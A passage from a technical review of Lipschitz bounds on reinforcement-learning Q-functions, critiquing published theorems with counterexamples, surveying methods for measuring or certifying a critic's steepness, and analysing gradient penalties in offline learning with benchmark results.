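The factor $\sqrt N$ comes from the last step of the proof. Each partial derivative is at most $B = L/(1-\gamma C)$ in size, so the gradient's length is at most $\sqrt N B$. But $L$ limits the length of the whole reward gradient, so at most one of its entries can be as large as $L$. The factor would be justified if $L$ limited the slope in each coordinate separately. For example, the reward $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ has a gradient of length 1, while the coordinate-by-coordinate bound is 1.41. With 17 coordinates, the factor is 4.1. We can avoid it by working with whole vectors and the norms of the matrices that transform them.

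The condition on $C$ is a bigger problem, because disturbances rarely stay in one coordinate. Suppose that under the optimal policy a position and a velocity evolve as $x' = 0.5x + 2v$ and $v' = 0.5v$, and the reward is $x$. A small change in the velocity now changes the next reward by twice as much. The same change one step later has no effect on that reward, which depends only on the position then. The condition would require $2 \le C\cdot 0$, so no finite $C$ works. Yet with $\gamma = 0.99$ the value's slope is only 1.98 in position and 7.76 in velocity. The condition also fails for rewards that depend only on speed whenever the current position affects the next speed, as joint angles do in a walking robot.

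The same example shows that, in several dimensions, whether the standard bound is finite can depend on the choice of units. One step can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of 2.1, so $\gamma L_P$ is above 1 and the bound is infinite, even though every disturbance eventually dies out. Measuring velocity in units a tenth as large reduces the factor to 0.61 and gives a bound on the velocity slope of 25 per original unit.

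Like Gelada and colleagues, Memarian and colleagues apply a condition on the optimal policy to a first step whose action is fixed. If the second cart's reward is $-|s|$, where $|s|$ is the distance before the move, the optimal policy brings $C$ down to 0 and the theorem gives a slope of 1, but the true slope reaches 1.99.

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, keep the vectors whole and so avoid $\sqrt N$. They assume deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy. Let $A$ bound the Frobenius norm of the dynamics' derivatives in state and action together, $B$ the norm of the policy's derivatives, and $\delta$ the slope of the reward. With $C = A^2\max(1,B^2)$, their result is

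$$\|\nabla_{s,a} Q^\pi\| \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2 C}} \qquad \text{if } \gamma^2C<1.$$

Above that limit, the bound grows with the number of steps left in the episode, an effect Blondé and colleagues call compounding variations. Their reward is a trained network that scores how closely the agent imitates an expert, so the designer can at least control $\delta$ directly.

However, the formula is too small because its proof replaces the square of a sum of gradients with the sum of their squares, which is wrong when the gradients point the same way. For a system with a single action, dynamics $s' = 0.5s$ and reward $s$, the true slope at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 1.98, but the formula gives 1.15. An earlier step, which combines the effects of the state and the policy, also drops cross terms. Correcting both steps gives $\delta/\big(1-\gamma A\sqrt{1+B^2}\big)$, which equals 1.98 in this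 example. For the second cart, $A$ is about 1.12, so neither the original nor the corrected formula gives a finite bound at any $k$.

### The action bound and its missing path

A limit on the action slope matters most for gradient penalties on actions, such as the one in GCMR. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation*, derived one to justify such a penalty in offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without further trials. Suppose the reward's gradient in the action has norm at most $L_r$, and a small change in the current action changes the next action by at most $L_{\pi,T} < 1$ times as much. With $N$ action coordinates, their Theorem 4.1 states that

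$$\|\nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\|_F \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt N\,L_r}{1-\gamma L_{\pi,T}}.$$

Since $L_{\pi,T}$ is below 1, replacing it with 1 gives the looser form $\sqrt N L_r/(1-\gamma)$, which needs no knowledge of the policy.

For the second cart, $N$ is 1 and $L_r$ is 0.5. A unit of command moves the cart half a metre, which changes the policy's next command by $0.5k$, so $L_{\pi,T} = 0.5k$. At $k=1$ the formula gives 0.99, which matches the true slope. At $k=0.2$ it gives 0.55, about an eighth of the true slope of 4.59.

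The error is in the first proposition of the proof, in the paper's Appendix B. Let $R$ be the reward one step later. The current action affects $R$ along two paths, and the chain rule adds them:

$$\frac{dR}{da_t} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t} \;+\; \frac{\partial R}{\partial a_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial a_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}.$$

The first term is the effect of arriving in a different state, and the second is the effect of the policy then choosing a different action. Gao and colleagues keep only the second term, and they do the same for every later reward, so the whole sum omits the direct effect of the state.

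An extra unit of command moves the cart 0.5 metres further along. If the policy did nothing, that displacement would remain one step later. The policy's response reduces it by $0.25k$, leaving $0.5 - 0.25k$, but the proof includes only the $0.25k$. At $k=1$ both quantities are 0.25, which is the only reason the formula matches there. At $k=0.2$ the true displacement is 0.45, but the proof includes only 0.05.

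| Second cart | True action slope | Formula of Gao and colleagues | Looser form $L_r/(1-\gamma)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1.5$ | 0.66 | 1.94 | 50 |
| $k=1$ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 50 |
| $k=0.2$ | 4.59 | 0.55 | 50 |
| $k=0$ | 50 | 0.5 | 50 |
| $s'=1.005s+0.5a$, $k=0$ | 99 | 0.5 | 50 |
| $k=1$, reward $-\lvert s\rvert$ | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

The row for $k=0$ is the clearest counterexample. A policy that ignores the state never changes its next action, so $L_{\pi,T}$ is zero and the formula counts only the current action's effect on the immediate reward, even though that action displaces the cart permanently. For $k$ between 1 and 2 the formula exceeds the true slope, but the theorem's assumptions don't restrict it to such policies.

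The looser form holds for the original cart whenever the policy does not drive it away from the target. It fails if the dynamics expand even slightly. With $s' = 1.005s + 0.5a$ and no correction, the true slope is 99. It also fails if the reward depends only on the current state, as in the last row. The current action cannot change that reward, so $L_r$ is 0 and both formulas imply that no action matters. Such rewards are common, and Memarian and colleagues assume one. More generally, the looser form is safe only if an action never affects a later reward more than it can affect the immediate one. Pushing a heavy object violates this condition, because a push moves the object only slightly at first and much more later.

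When the action has several coordinates, the proof also omits each coordinate's effect on the other coordinates of the next action. It includes only the effect on the same coordinate, so it does not cover an arm whose shoulder movement prompts an elbow movement. The factor $\sqrt N$ does not correct for this because it does not depend on how strongly the coordinates interact.

A sound action bound takes one line. Since $Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V^\pi(s')$, the slope in the action is at most

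$$L_r^a + \gamma L_P^a L_V,$$

a step that appears inside the proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. With $k=0.2$ and the exact value slope of 8.26, it gives $0.5 + 0.99\cdot0.5\cdot8.26 = 4.59$. It is also exact for the expanding cart, where $L_V$ is 199. The hard part is now $L_V$, which depends on everything that happens after the first step. The theorem seemed attractive because it replaced that long-run quantity with the policy's response over a single step, and no single-step response of the policy can do that job.

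### Expanding dynamics, contacts and jumps

If nearby states separate too fast, the true slope can become infinite, even without randomness, choice or sudden events. In a one-action example from Maran and colleagues, $s' = 1.15s$, clipped to $[-1, 1]$, and the reward is $s$. With $\gamma = 0.75$, the value's slope at zero is 7.27, which equals the standard bound. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the product $\gamma L_P$ is 1.035 and the slope at zero is infinite. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang and Blanchet, 2026) gives a similar example in which the state doubles at each step until it reaches 1. For a suitable Lipschitz reward and $\gamma = 0.71$, the value of state $x$ is $\sqrt x$, which is infinitely steep at zero.

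The value does not become wholly irregular in such cases. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) shows that when the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant $L$ above $1/\gamma$, a disturbance of size $\varepsilon$ changes the value by at most a constant times $\varepsilon^\beta$, with

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\ln L}.$$

This property is called Hölder continuity, and it can be very weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1.1$, the exponent is 0.105, so making the disturbance a million times smaller reduces the guaranteed limit by only a factor of about four.

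A one-step Lipschitz constant also overstates how fast trajectories separate if they move apart at some steps and converge at others. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) instead uses the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. The value is Lipschitz at a starting state if this exponent is below $-\ln\gamma$, which is about 0.01 per step at $\gamma = 0.99$. A controller can meet this condition even when the uncontrolled system does not. For the cart with $s' = 1.02s + 0.5a$, the standard bound on $Q^*$ is infinite, but the Q-function of an agent that moves straight to the target has a slope of 1.02 in the state.

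Contacts also break the assumptions. Suppose two feet come down at one metre per second, one a micrometre lower than the other. If only the lower foot touches the floor just before the time step ends, their velocities are then zero and one metre per second. The next states are a million times further apart than the starting states, if metres and metres per second count equally, and this ratio grows as the starting gap shrinks. $L_P$ is therefore infinite, and so is every bound that contains it. The true value may still be smooth, because a moment later both feet are on the floor in almost the same position. This fits Banjanin and Burden's finding that contacts at separate moments generally leave the value smooth. Trajectories that separate at a cliff, however, never come back together.

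Randomness can make $L_P$ finite again. If the foot's height varies randomly with a standard deviation of one millimetre, the probability of touching down changes by at most 0.4 per millimetre of starting height, or 400 per metre. The contact then contributes about 400 to $L_P$ instead of infinity. This is still far above $1/\gamma$, so the standard bound does not apply.

A discontinuous policy makes $L_\pi$ infinite, and the true Q-function may then be discontinuous too. Suppose the second cart moves straight to its target when it is more than half a metre away, but otherwise stands still, as a controller with a dead band would. A command that leaves it just over half a metre away gives a return of −0.5. One that leaves it exactly half a metre away gives −50, because the cart then stays there forever. These two commands can be arbitrarily close, so the Q-function has no finite Lipschitz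 constant in the action. With a discrete list of actions, the fixed-policy bound rarely applies to a deterministic policy, because Le Lan and colleagues prove that on a connected state space such a policy is continuous only if it always takes the same action. Jumps in an optimal policy do little harm, as the example $Q = s\cdot a$ showed, and do not affect the bound on $Q^*$.

Changing the objective can restore a finite slope. Wang and Blanchet consider an agent that plans for the worst case, in which an adversary may shift each next-state distribution by a Wasserstein distance of up to $\eta$. For rewards between 0 and $R$, their argument bounds the slope of the worst-case optimal value by

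$$L_r + \frac{L_P\,R}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta},$$

with no requirement that $\gamma L_P$ be below 1. The adversary could have produced a small difference between two starting states anyway, so the worst-case value already allows for most of it. With $R = 1$, $L_P = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the second term is 1,000, which is finite but much too large to serve as a useful penalty threshold. $L_P$ must also still be finite, so hard contacts remain excluded. The choice of distance matters as well: if the adversary's budget is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, it cannot alter a deterministic transition at all, and the infinitely steep value in their example stays as it was.

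## Measuring the steepness of a trained critic

Unlike the true Q-function, a trained critic has known weights, and we can compute its output and gradient at any input. Its Lipschitz constant is still hard to find. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) report in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

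Practical methods either test particular inputs, and may miss the steepest place, or bound all inputs at once, and usually overshoot.

### Sampling and searching

The gradient norm at a sampled point takes the least compute to measure. One backward pass through the critic gives the gradient with respect to both the state and the action, and splitting that vector gives a separate norm for each. The norm at a point is never larger than the local Lipschitz constant around it, as Xu and Sivaranjani note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), so the largest norm in a sample is a lower bound on the constant for the sampled region.

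The size of the error depends on whether the samples hit the steep regions. Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 has slope 1 everywhere except on a strip of width 0.01, where its slope is 50. One uniform sample misses the strip with probability 0.99, so 100 samples all miss it with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, and the estimate is then 1 instead of 50. Reducing the probability of missing the strip to 5 per cent takes about 300 samples. The problem gets much worse in higher dimensions. If a critic with 17 inputs is steep only when every input lies in the upper half of its range, the steep region fills one part in 131,072 of the space. Sampling from the replay buffer avoids states the agent never visits, but the estimate covers only the recorded points and not their neighbourhoods.

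Extreme value theory can be used to extrapolate beyond the sample. Luo and colleagues describe CLEVER, a 2018 method that samples gradient norms near an input, fits a distribution to the largest ones and uses the distribution's upper end as the estimate. The estimates are often close, but they come with no guarantee and can be too high or too low. In the strip example, a sample that misses the strip contains only slopes of 1, and no distribution fitted to those can produce an estimate of 50.

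A finite difference divides the change in the critic's output between two inputs by the distance between them. It takes two forward passes and needs no gradient, but it underestimates the steepest slope because it averages the slope along the line between the two points. In the strip example, at least one of 100 random pairs of points 0.1 apart almost certainly straddles the whole strip, giving a ratio of 5.9. Finite differences therefore detect the strip far more reliably than sampled gradients do, but understate its slope by a factor of eight.

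When a critic has many inputs, a random step is usually nearly perpendicular to the gradient. In 17 dimensions, the ratio of the change in Q to the step length is typically only about a quarter of the gradient norm. If the steps are very small, rounding errors can make the ratio too high. For example, standard 32-bit arithmetic stores a value near 500 only to within about 0.000015, so with a step of 0.00001, rounding alone can change the ratio by 3.

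Using the critic's gradient to choose the direction works better. Chen and colleagues compute the gradient at a state, move every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the value, and evaluate the critic again at the new state $\hat s$. Computing the ratio $|Q(s,a)-Q(\hat s,a)|/\varepsilon$ takes one backward pass and one extra forward pass. The denominator is the largest change in any one coordinate, whereas the Euclidean length of the step is $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ for $N$ coordinates. For a linear critic, the ratio equals the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which with 17 state variables can be up to 4.1 times the gradient's length. Dividing by $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ instead makes the result comparable with the Euclidean constants used so far.

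A full search repeats such steps. Barbara and colleagues look for an input $x$ and a disturbance $v$, no longer than $\varepsilon$, that maximise

$$\frac{\|f(x+v)-f(x)\|}{\|v\|}.$$

They use projected gradient ascent, which takes a step uphill and shortens $v$ to the permitted length whenever it becomes too long. In the strip example, a search that starts with one point on each side of the strip can move them together until both are inside, where the ratio is 50. If both points start far from the strip, the ratio is 1 in every direction, so the search has no gradient to follow. Each start requires many forward and backward passes, and the result is still a lower bound.

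Luo and colleagues use gradient ascent to maximize the norm of the critic's input gradient, which requires a twice-differentiable network. This fails for a ReLU critic because its gradient is constant on each linear piece, so the gradient norm has zero slope almost everywhere. Comparing the critic's outputs at two points avoids this problem because the points can lie on different pieces.

Barbara and colleagues ran their search on policy networks for the video game Pong that have a certified upper bound by design, so the true Lipschitz constant lies between the value the search found and the certified bound. With Sandwich layers, the certified bound was 5 and the search found 4.16 on average, so it can't have missed much. With spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by the layer's norm, the certified bound was 100 and the search found 42.4. We can't tell from these two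 numbers alone whether the search was weak or the certificate loose. For an ordinary network with no certificate, the search found 738, and the true constant could be far higher. The empirical constants that Memarian and colleagues report for policies could also be well below the true values.

### The product of layer norms

The simplest upper bound is the product of the norms of the critic's weight matrices. A matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU units don't stretch vectors, so the whole network can't stretch a vector by more than this product. To bound the slope with respect to the action alone, we can keep only the columns of the first weight matrix that multiply the action.

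Computing the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix takes almost no time. The usual method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early can give a value slightly too small to be a valid bound. For layers of 256 units, the size Chen and colleagues use in their critics, an exact calculation is fast enough to avoid this problem.

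The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Consider the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)$, which outputs zero for every input. Its first layer has weights 3 and 3, with norm $3\sqrt2$, and its second has weights 1 and −1, with norm $\sqrt2$. The product is 6, but the true constant is 0 because the first layer's two outputs are always equal and the second layer responds only to their difference. The product is computed as if the direction each layer stretches most were also the one to which the next layer is most sensitive.

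The effect of this misalignment compounds with depth. Luo and colleagues recount a calculation by Virmaux and Scaman for wide networks in which these directions are random and unrelated. In such networks, each hidden layer makes the product too large by a factor of about $\pi$, so a critic with two hidden layers would have a true constant about a tenth of the product. Training correlates the layers, however, so this is only a rough guide, and dividing the product by ten is not safe.

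The product of the layers' norms does not depend on where the input lies, so it also cannot give a local bound. In an extreme example from Xu and Sivaranjani, a random network with 30 layers of 128 units, the product is $3.07\times10^{10}$, while the gradient norm at the centre of the region they study is 0.0015.

### Certified bounds

Tighter upper bounds come from limits on how a ReLU unit responds to its input. If the input changes by $z$, the output changes by some amount $y$ between 0 and $z$, so $y(z-y)\ge0$. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, multiplies this inequality by a non-negative weight for each unit and chooses the weights that give the smallest bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Finding these weights is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

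The small network above shows how such a proof works. Let its input change by $x$ and its two ReLU outputs by $y_1$ and $y_2$. With a weight of 2 on each unit's inequality,

$$9x^2-(y_1-y_2)^2 = (3x-y_1-y_2)^2 + 2y_1(3x-y_1) + 2y_2(3x-y_2).$$

No term on the right can be negative, so the output changes by at most $3|x|$. This bound is half the product of the layer norms but still not zero. LipSDP treats the two units separately, so its bound also covers the case where one is on and the other is off, which never happens here because their inputs are identical.

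LipSDP takes a lot of time and memory on deep networks because its matrix grows with depth, as *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) explains. ECLipsE, a successor by Xu and Sivaranjani, solves a small problem for each layer in turn, and its memory use does not grow with depth. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small problem with a formula. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) show that this formula sets a free parameter $c$ to 1, although any value between 0 and 2 gives a valid bound. For the small network, the bound is $\sqrt{18/c}$, so raising $c$ from 1 to 1.9 lowers it from 4.24 to 3.08, which is close to LipSDP's answer and doesn't require a solver. The best choice of $c$ varies from network to network.

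All these bounds are global. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead bounds the slope within a small region around a chosen input. The method first computes the range of each unit's input over that region. If the range is entirely positive, the unit has slope 1. If it is entirely negative, the slope is 0, and otherwise the slope may be anything from 0 to 1. The method then carries linear upper and lower limits on the gradient back through the layers, a technique called linear relaxation. If time allows, it also takes a unit whose slope is not fixed, bounds the network's slope separately with that unit on and off, and keeps the larger bound.

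| Method | Estimate for $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient at a sampled point | 0 (correct) |
| Product of layer norms | 6 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 4.24 |
| Syed and Hu's variant, $c=1.9$ | 3.08 |
| LipSDP | 3 |
| Linear relaxation, within 0.5 of $x=0$ | 3 |
| Linear relaxation, within 0.5 of $x=1$ | 0 (correct) |

On a three-layer network with 32 units per layer, the exact Lipschitz constant was 12.13. Shi and colleagues' linear relaxation bound came within a few per cent of it, while the layer-norm product was 24.31. Jordan and Dimakis's exact method took 16 seconds on this network. With 64 units per layer, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its upper bound by then was 103, worse than the layer-norm product of 33. Linear relaxation with splitting gave 16.3 in 14 seconds. On a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits, it gave an average bound of 397 in 52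 seconds per image, or 688 in five seconds without splitting. The layer-norm product was 3,257.

Shi and colleagues measure an input change by its largest coordinate, as in Chen and colleagues' ratio. For a critic, which has a single output, their bound therefore also holds for the Euclidean constant, though it may be several times too large.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) add local information to the semidefinite approach. At each layer, their method uses the bounds already found to calculate how far each unit's input can move within the region, narrows the range of slopes to match, and then solves a small semidefinite program. The running time grows in proportion to depth. Within one hour, they certified random networks with up to 70 layers and 120 units per layer. For the 30-layer network above, the certified bound fell almost to the gradient norm at the centre once the region was small enough.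 A sampled gradient is thus a fair estimate of the local constant on a very small ball, and this method can confirm it.

Depth is rarely a problem with critics. The critics that Chen and colleagues use have only two hidden layers, but each layer has 256 units, more than any Xu and Sivaranjani tested, and the small programs grow with the width of neighbouring layers. The number of states is a bigger obstacle. Chen and colleagues keep up to a million transitions in the replay buffer, and certifying a ball around the state in each one would take 58 days at five seconds per ball. A researcher can realistically certify balls around only a few hundred states, and may miss the steepest neighbourhood.

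Evidence that local Lipschitz constants track robustness comes from classifiers. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two digit classifiers with the same architecture, one of them with a gradient penalty. The penalised network had smaller certified local constants at every radius they tried, and it misclassified adversarially perturbed inputs less often. One would hope to find the same relation in critics, but the comparison covers only two networks, and a classifier, unlike a critic, does not have to satisfy a Bellman equation.

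### Estimating a constant from recorded data

Some methods need a Lipschitz constant for the true Q-function, which can't be found by examining a critic. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration*, use one to evaluate a policy from transitions that other policies generated. They consider every Q-function that has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\eta$ and satisfies the Bellman equation at each recorded transition, and report the highest and lowest returns these functions allow. If $\eta$ is below the true constant, the interval may exclude the true return. If $\eta$ is too large, the interval is too wide to be useful, since the upper bound on its width is proportional to $\eta$.

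Tang and colleagues prove that the data usually put no upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. Suppose two different Lipschitz functions satisfy the Bellman equation at every recorded transition, and let $G$ be their difference. The rewards cancel, so $G$ at each recorded state and action equals $\gamma$ times its expected value at the next state and action. Either function plus any multiple of $G$ therefore still satisfies the equation at every recorded transition, and a large enough multiple makes the sum arbitrarily steep. The simplest example of $G$ is a narrow spike at a state that does not appear in the data.

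An upper limit therefore needs an assumption about the environment. Tang and colleagues use the standard bound $L_r/(1-\gamma L_P)$, where $L_r$ and $L_P$ limit how fast rewards and next states change. They estimate each constant as the largest ratio over all pairs of recorded transitions. Their pendulum experiment uses 3,000 transitions by default, or about 4.5 million pairs. Each ratio is a finite difference, so the maximum tends to underestimate the true constant, as does the maximum over a training batch in GCMR.

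A small error in estimating $L_P$ can cause a large error in the bound. With $\gamma=0.95$ and a true $L_P$ of 1.04, the bound is 83 times $L_r$. An estimate of 1.00, which is 4 per cent too low, reduces the bound to 20 times $L_r$. For a simulator of HIV treatment, Tang and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ to 0.75 to get a reasonable constant from the formula.

Randomness causes the opposite error, an overestimate. Tang and colleagues' estimator relies on their assumption that rewards and transitions are deterministic. If two recorded states are 0.001 apart and noise alone separates their successors by 0.01, the ratio is 10 even when the underlying dynamics do not stretch distances. More data then push the maximum ratio higher, because they include closer pairs.

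Tang and colleagues add a consistency check to guard against a constant $\eta$ that is too low. If a recorded point has value $q$, the Q-function at distance $d$ from it must lie between $q-\eta d$ and $q+\eta d$. Their algorithm combines these limits with the Bellman equation to produce an upper and a lower curve. If the upper curve falls below the lower one anywhere, no function with constant $\eta$ fits the data, so they multiply $\eta$ by 1.1 and run the algorithm again. For example, suppose two points one unit apart have known values of 0 and 5. A constant of 3 fails because the value can rise by at most 3 over that distance. Six increases bring the constant to 5.3, which passes.

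The check can show that a constant is too small, but passing it doesn't prove that the constant is large enough. In the simple case, a constant of 5.3 would pass even if the true function had a slope of 500 somewhere between the two points. Tang and colleagues report that their first estimate usually passed, but this is reassuring only if the data are dense enough for the check to catch a bad estimate.

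Tang and colleagues prove the formula only for the optimal policy and for policies that ignore the state. They suggest also using it for policies close to optimal, but such policies can have Q-functions with jumps. For example, if the second cart's dead band shrinks from half a metre to a millimetre, the policy loses at most 0.1 in return, but its Q-function still jumps at the edge of the band.

### From the critic to the true Q-function

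Suppose a certified bound shows that a critic's slope is at most $L$ throughout a region. The critic's values then cannot change suddenly there, and its ranking of actions withstands small sensor errors wherever the action gap is wide enough. Carrying the result over to the true Q-function requires a limit on the critic's error. If the critic is within $e$ of the truth throughout the region, any two points $x$ and $y$ in it satisfy

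$$|Q(x)-Q(y)| \le L\|x-y\| + 2e.$$

Over a distance $d$, the true function's average slope is therefore at most $L+2e/d$. With $L=5$ and $e=0.1$, this bound is 5.2 over a distance of 1 and 25 over a distance of 0.01, and grows without limit as the distance shrinks. An accurate, smooth critic rules out large changes in true value over long distances, much like the coarse slope of Gottesman and colleagues, but not small, abrupt jumps.

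The error $e$ is hard to know. A low training loss does not limit it because, by the argument of Tang and colleagues, a critic can satisfy the Bellman equation at every recorded transition and still be far from the true Q-function elsewhere. A gradient penalty makes the error harder to judge, since it lowers the measured constant whether or not the true function is flat. For example, the true value may be steep where a walking robot's foot meets the floor, so a gentle critic slope there could be an error.

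To test a critic's slope directly, one can start a simulator from two nearby states, take the same action in both, follow the policy afterwards and compare the returns. If the returns differ by much more than the critic's values do, the critic is too flat between the two states. One run from each state is enough if the simulator and the policy are deterministic. If returns vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 and the states are 0.1 apart, measuring the slope to within about 1 takes 20,000 independent runs from each. Fujimoto and colleagues also compared critics with actual returns, but they compared average values, and a critic whose average is right can still have the wrong slope.

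## Training a critic to stay smooth

Ordinary training fits the critic's values at the sampled actions and leaves its slope unconstrained. A gradient penalty adds a cost for steepness. At each update, training draws a state $s$ from the replay buffer, picks an action $a$, differentiates the critic with respect to the action and takes the length of the resulting gradient. It then subtracts a threshold $c$, replaces a negative result with zero, squares what is left and adds the batch average to the usual loss with a weight $\lambda$:

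$$\mathbb{E}\big(Q_\phi(s,a)-y\big)^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\max\big(0,\ \|\nabla_a Q_\phi(s,a)\|-c\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $y$ is the target from the Bellman equation. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and costs 16, while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) costs nothing. The penalty is called one-sided because it never pushes a gentle slope to become steeper.

The loss already contains a gradient, so differentiating it with respect to the critic's weights adds a second round of differentiation to each penalised update. This is the main computational overhead. The method works for ReLU critics too, because their gradient on each linear piece still changes with the weights.

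The critic's slope can exceed the threshold $c$. For the second cart with $k=0.2$, the true action slope is 4.59. If the cart is far from its target, the recorded commands are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the critic is linear in the command, then with $\lambda=1$ and $c=1$ the fitted slope settles at 1.90, where the effects of the data and the penalty balance. If the penalty is applied only every fifth update, the slope settles at about 3.2, which is more than three times the threshold but still below the true slope.

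### From image generators to critics

The penalty comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces fake data, such as images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish it from real data. Gulrajani and colleagues introduced the penalty in 2017 for a version in which the discriminator estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two kinds of data. That distance is defined using only functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the limit on the slope was known in advance. Their penalty was two-sided, pulling the gradient norm towards 1 from both above and below.

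Researchers then applied the idea to imitation learning, using a discriminator's output as the agent's reward. Blondé and colleagues found that they had to constrain the slope of this reward network for their imitation agents to learn, and that a gradient penalty gave the best trade-off among the simple regularisers they tried. They describe a later comparison of more than 500,000 trained agents, in which weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, often did as well as the gradient penalty. Some of the benefit may therefore come from regularisation in general.

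A critic learns a Q-function, whose definition, unlike a discriminator's, does not set its slope to 1. The right slope depends on the task.

### Offline data of mixed quality

Gao and colleagues applied the penalty to the critic itself in offline learning. They started from TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that trains the actor to maximize the critic's value while penalizing departures from the recorded actions. To imitate messy real-world logs, they replaced part of an expert dataset with transitions from a random policy. For example, the Walker2d dataset with 30 per cent random data has about 700,000 expert transitions and 300,000 random ones.

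On such data, TD3+BC often learned well at first and then collapsed. Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. As the actor improves, it chooses actions unlike the recorded ones in states that only the random policy visited. The critic has no data on these actions, and its gradient with respect to the action becomes extremely large. The actor follows that gradient to actions even further from the recorded ones, and their estimated values then enter the critic's training targets.

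The penalty is meant to break this loop. Every fifth training step, the code draws 16 random actions for each state in the batch and penalises both of TD3's critics wherever the gradient norm exceeds 1. Taking the actions from the dataset or the current policy instead made no significant difference.

Their second change, which they call constraint relaxation, weights the imitation term by the critic's value for the recorded action, so that training pushes the actor less strongly to copy bad actions. The table gives average scores on Walker2d over five training runs, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. CQL and IQL are two other offline methods.

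| Random data | TD3+BC | TD3+BC with both changes | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 104.5 | 102.9 | 104.0 | 105.6 |
| 10% | 98.8 | 104.1 | 100.8 | 105.2 |
| 30% | 14.2 | 104.3 | 97.8 | 102.9 |
| 50% | 8.6 | 104.4 | 93.2 | 92.2 |
| 70% | 19.6 | 100.2 | 77.0 | 67.6 |

The gradient penalty restores the score from 14.2 to 104.3, but CQL and IQL also do well on the same dataset without one. The penalty has a large advantage over them only when most of the data are random. Simple filtering did not help, as TD3+BC scored 3.5 when trained on only the 70 per cent of transitions with the highest immediate rewards.

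Walker2d is also the most favourable of the three locomotion tasks, accounting for four-fifths of the total improvement over TD3+BC. On Hopper, plain TD3+BC still scored 112.0 with 70 per cent random data, so there was no lost performance to recover. On HalfCheetah with the same share of random data, the two changes raised the score from 67.6 to 99.8. Gao and colleagues also tested a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom, mixing expert data with data from imperfect imitators. With 30 per cent imitator data, the score for opening a door rose from 0 to 105.2. Across all the hand tasks, though, IQL had a higher total score (1,963) than TD3+BC with both changes (1,861).

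In an ablation on Walker2d, Gao and colleagues added each change separately. With 30 or 50 per cent random data, the penalty stabilised the critic and prevented complete collapse, and constraint relaxation then brought the score back to expert level. With 10 per cent random data, or with a mixture of expert and mediocre behaviour, the critic didn't collapse and relaxation worked alone, though it worked better with the penalty. They present these results in a box plot and give no table of scores for the penalty alone, so we can't tell exactly how much of the 90-point gain is due to the penalty. It seems to be necessary on the worst data, but not enough by itself to reach the headline score.

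The penalty can also do harm. On the standard Hopper dataset of mediocre behaviour, Gao and colleagues list a score of 99.5 for TD3+BC and 30.8 for the version with both the penalty and constraint relaxation. Pure imitation scores 30.0. The TD3+BC score may come from a different set of runs, since other baseline scores in the comparison differ from their own reruns, but the drop is too large to dismiss. If the critic is too flat, the imitation term determines the actor's behaviour, and the agent scores about as well as pure imitation. The penalty is therefore a more likely cause than constraint relaxation, which weakens imitation. Their tests of different penalty weights support this explanation. On the mixture of expert and mediocre data, weights of 0.01 to 0.05 stabilised training and large ones restricted the critic too much, though they recommend weights between 1 and 5 for datasets with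 at least 30 per cent random data.

A million training steps took 173 minutes with both changes and 160 without them, an increase of 8 per cent. The penalty adds little time partly because it runs so rarely. If it caused all 13 extra minutes, applying it at every step would add about 65 minutes, or 41 per cent.

### Why penalising state gradients did worse

Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the critic's gradient with respect to the state and found that this performed much worse. They give no scores or explanation, but at least three reasons are plausible.

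One difference between the action and state gradients is their scale. The first cart's Q-function has a slope of 0.18 in the command and 1.82 in the position, so a threshold of 1 would not affect the action slope but would penalise the state slope, even though it is correct. A walking robot also has more state variables than motors, and each state variable can add to the length of the state gradient.

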